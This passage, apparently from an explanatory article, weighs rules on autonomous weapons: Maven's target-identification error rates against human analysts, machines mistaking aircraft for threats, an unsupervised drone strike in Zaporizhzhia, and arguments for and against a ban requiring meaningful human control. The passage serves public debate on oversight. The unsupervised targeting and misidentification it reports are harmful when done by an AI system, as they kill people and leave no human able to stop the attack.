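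However, American rules already allow supervised weapons to fire by themselves against such attacks, as Patriot does in automatic mode, so the need for fast interceptors doesn't justify relaxing the rules in general. Attacks on ground targets are harder to hand over to software. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since then, but a force that wants to remove the human reviewer should first publish figures showing that it has.

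Ramos sets a similar limit. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little clutter, but not in close combat among civilians. He may be too optimistic about the sky, where people or machines mistook the Tornado, the Iranian airliner and both F/A-18s for threats.

Campaigners want to ban weapons that nobody can supervise. Hehir wants binding rules that require meaningful human control, and says that 130 governments have declared support for a binding instrument. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia illustrates their best argument. If it had no antenna, an operator could not have stopped it after launch, regardless of training, time or authority.

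Opponents reply that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it, and that inspectors would struggle to enforce it because a software setting can determine whether the same drone needs approval. Ukraine would give up a way to fight through jamming, while Russia might keep it. Even so, Hehir lists Ukraine's president among those who have called for strong rules on military AI. A narrow ban on weapons that search for people without a link to an operator would still allow missile defences and drones that finish an attack on a vehicle someone has chosen. It would not have prevented the strike on Minab, which people approved.
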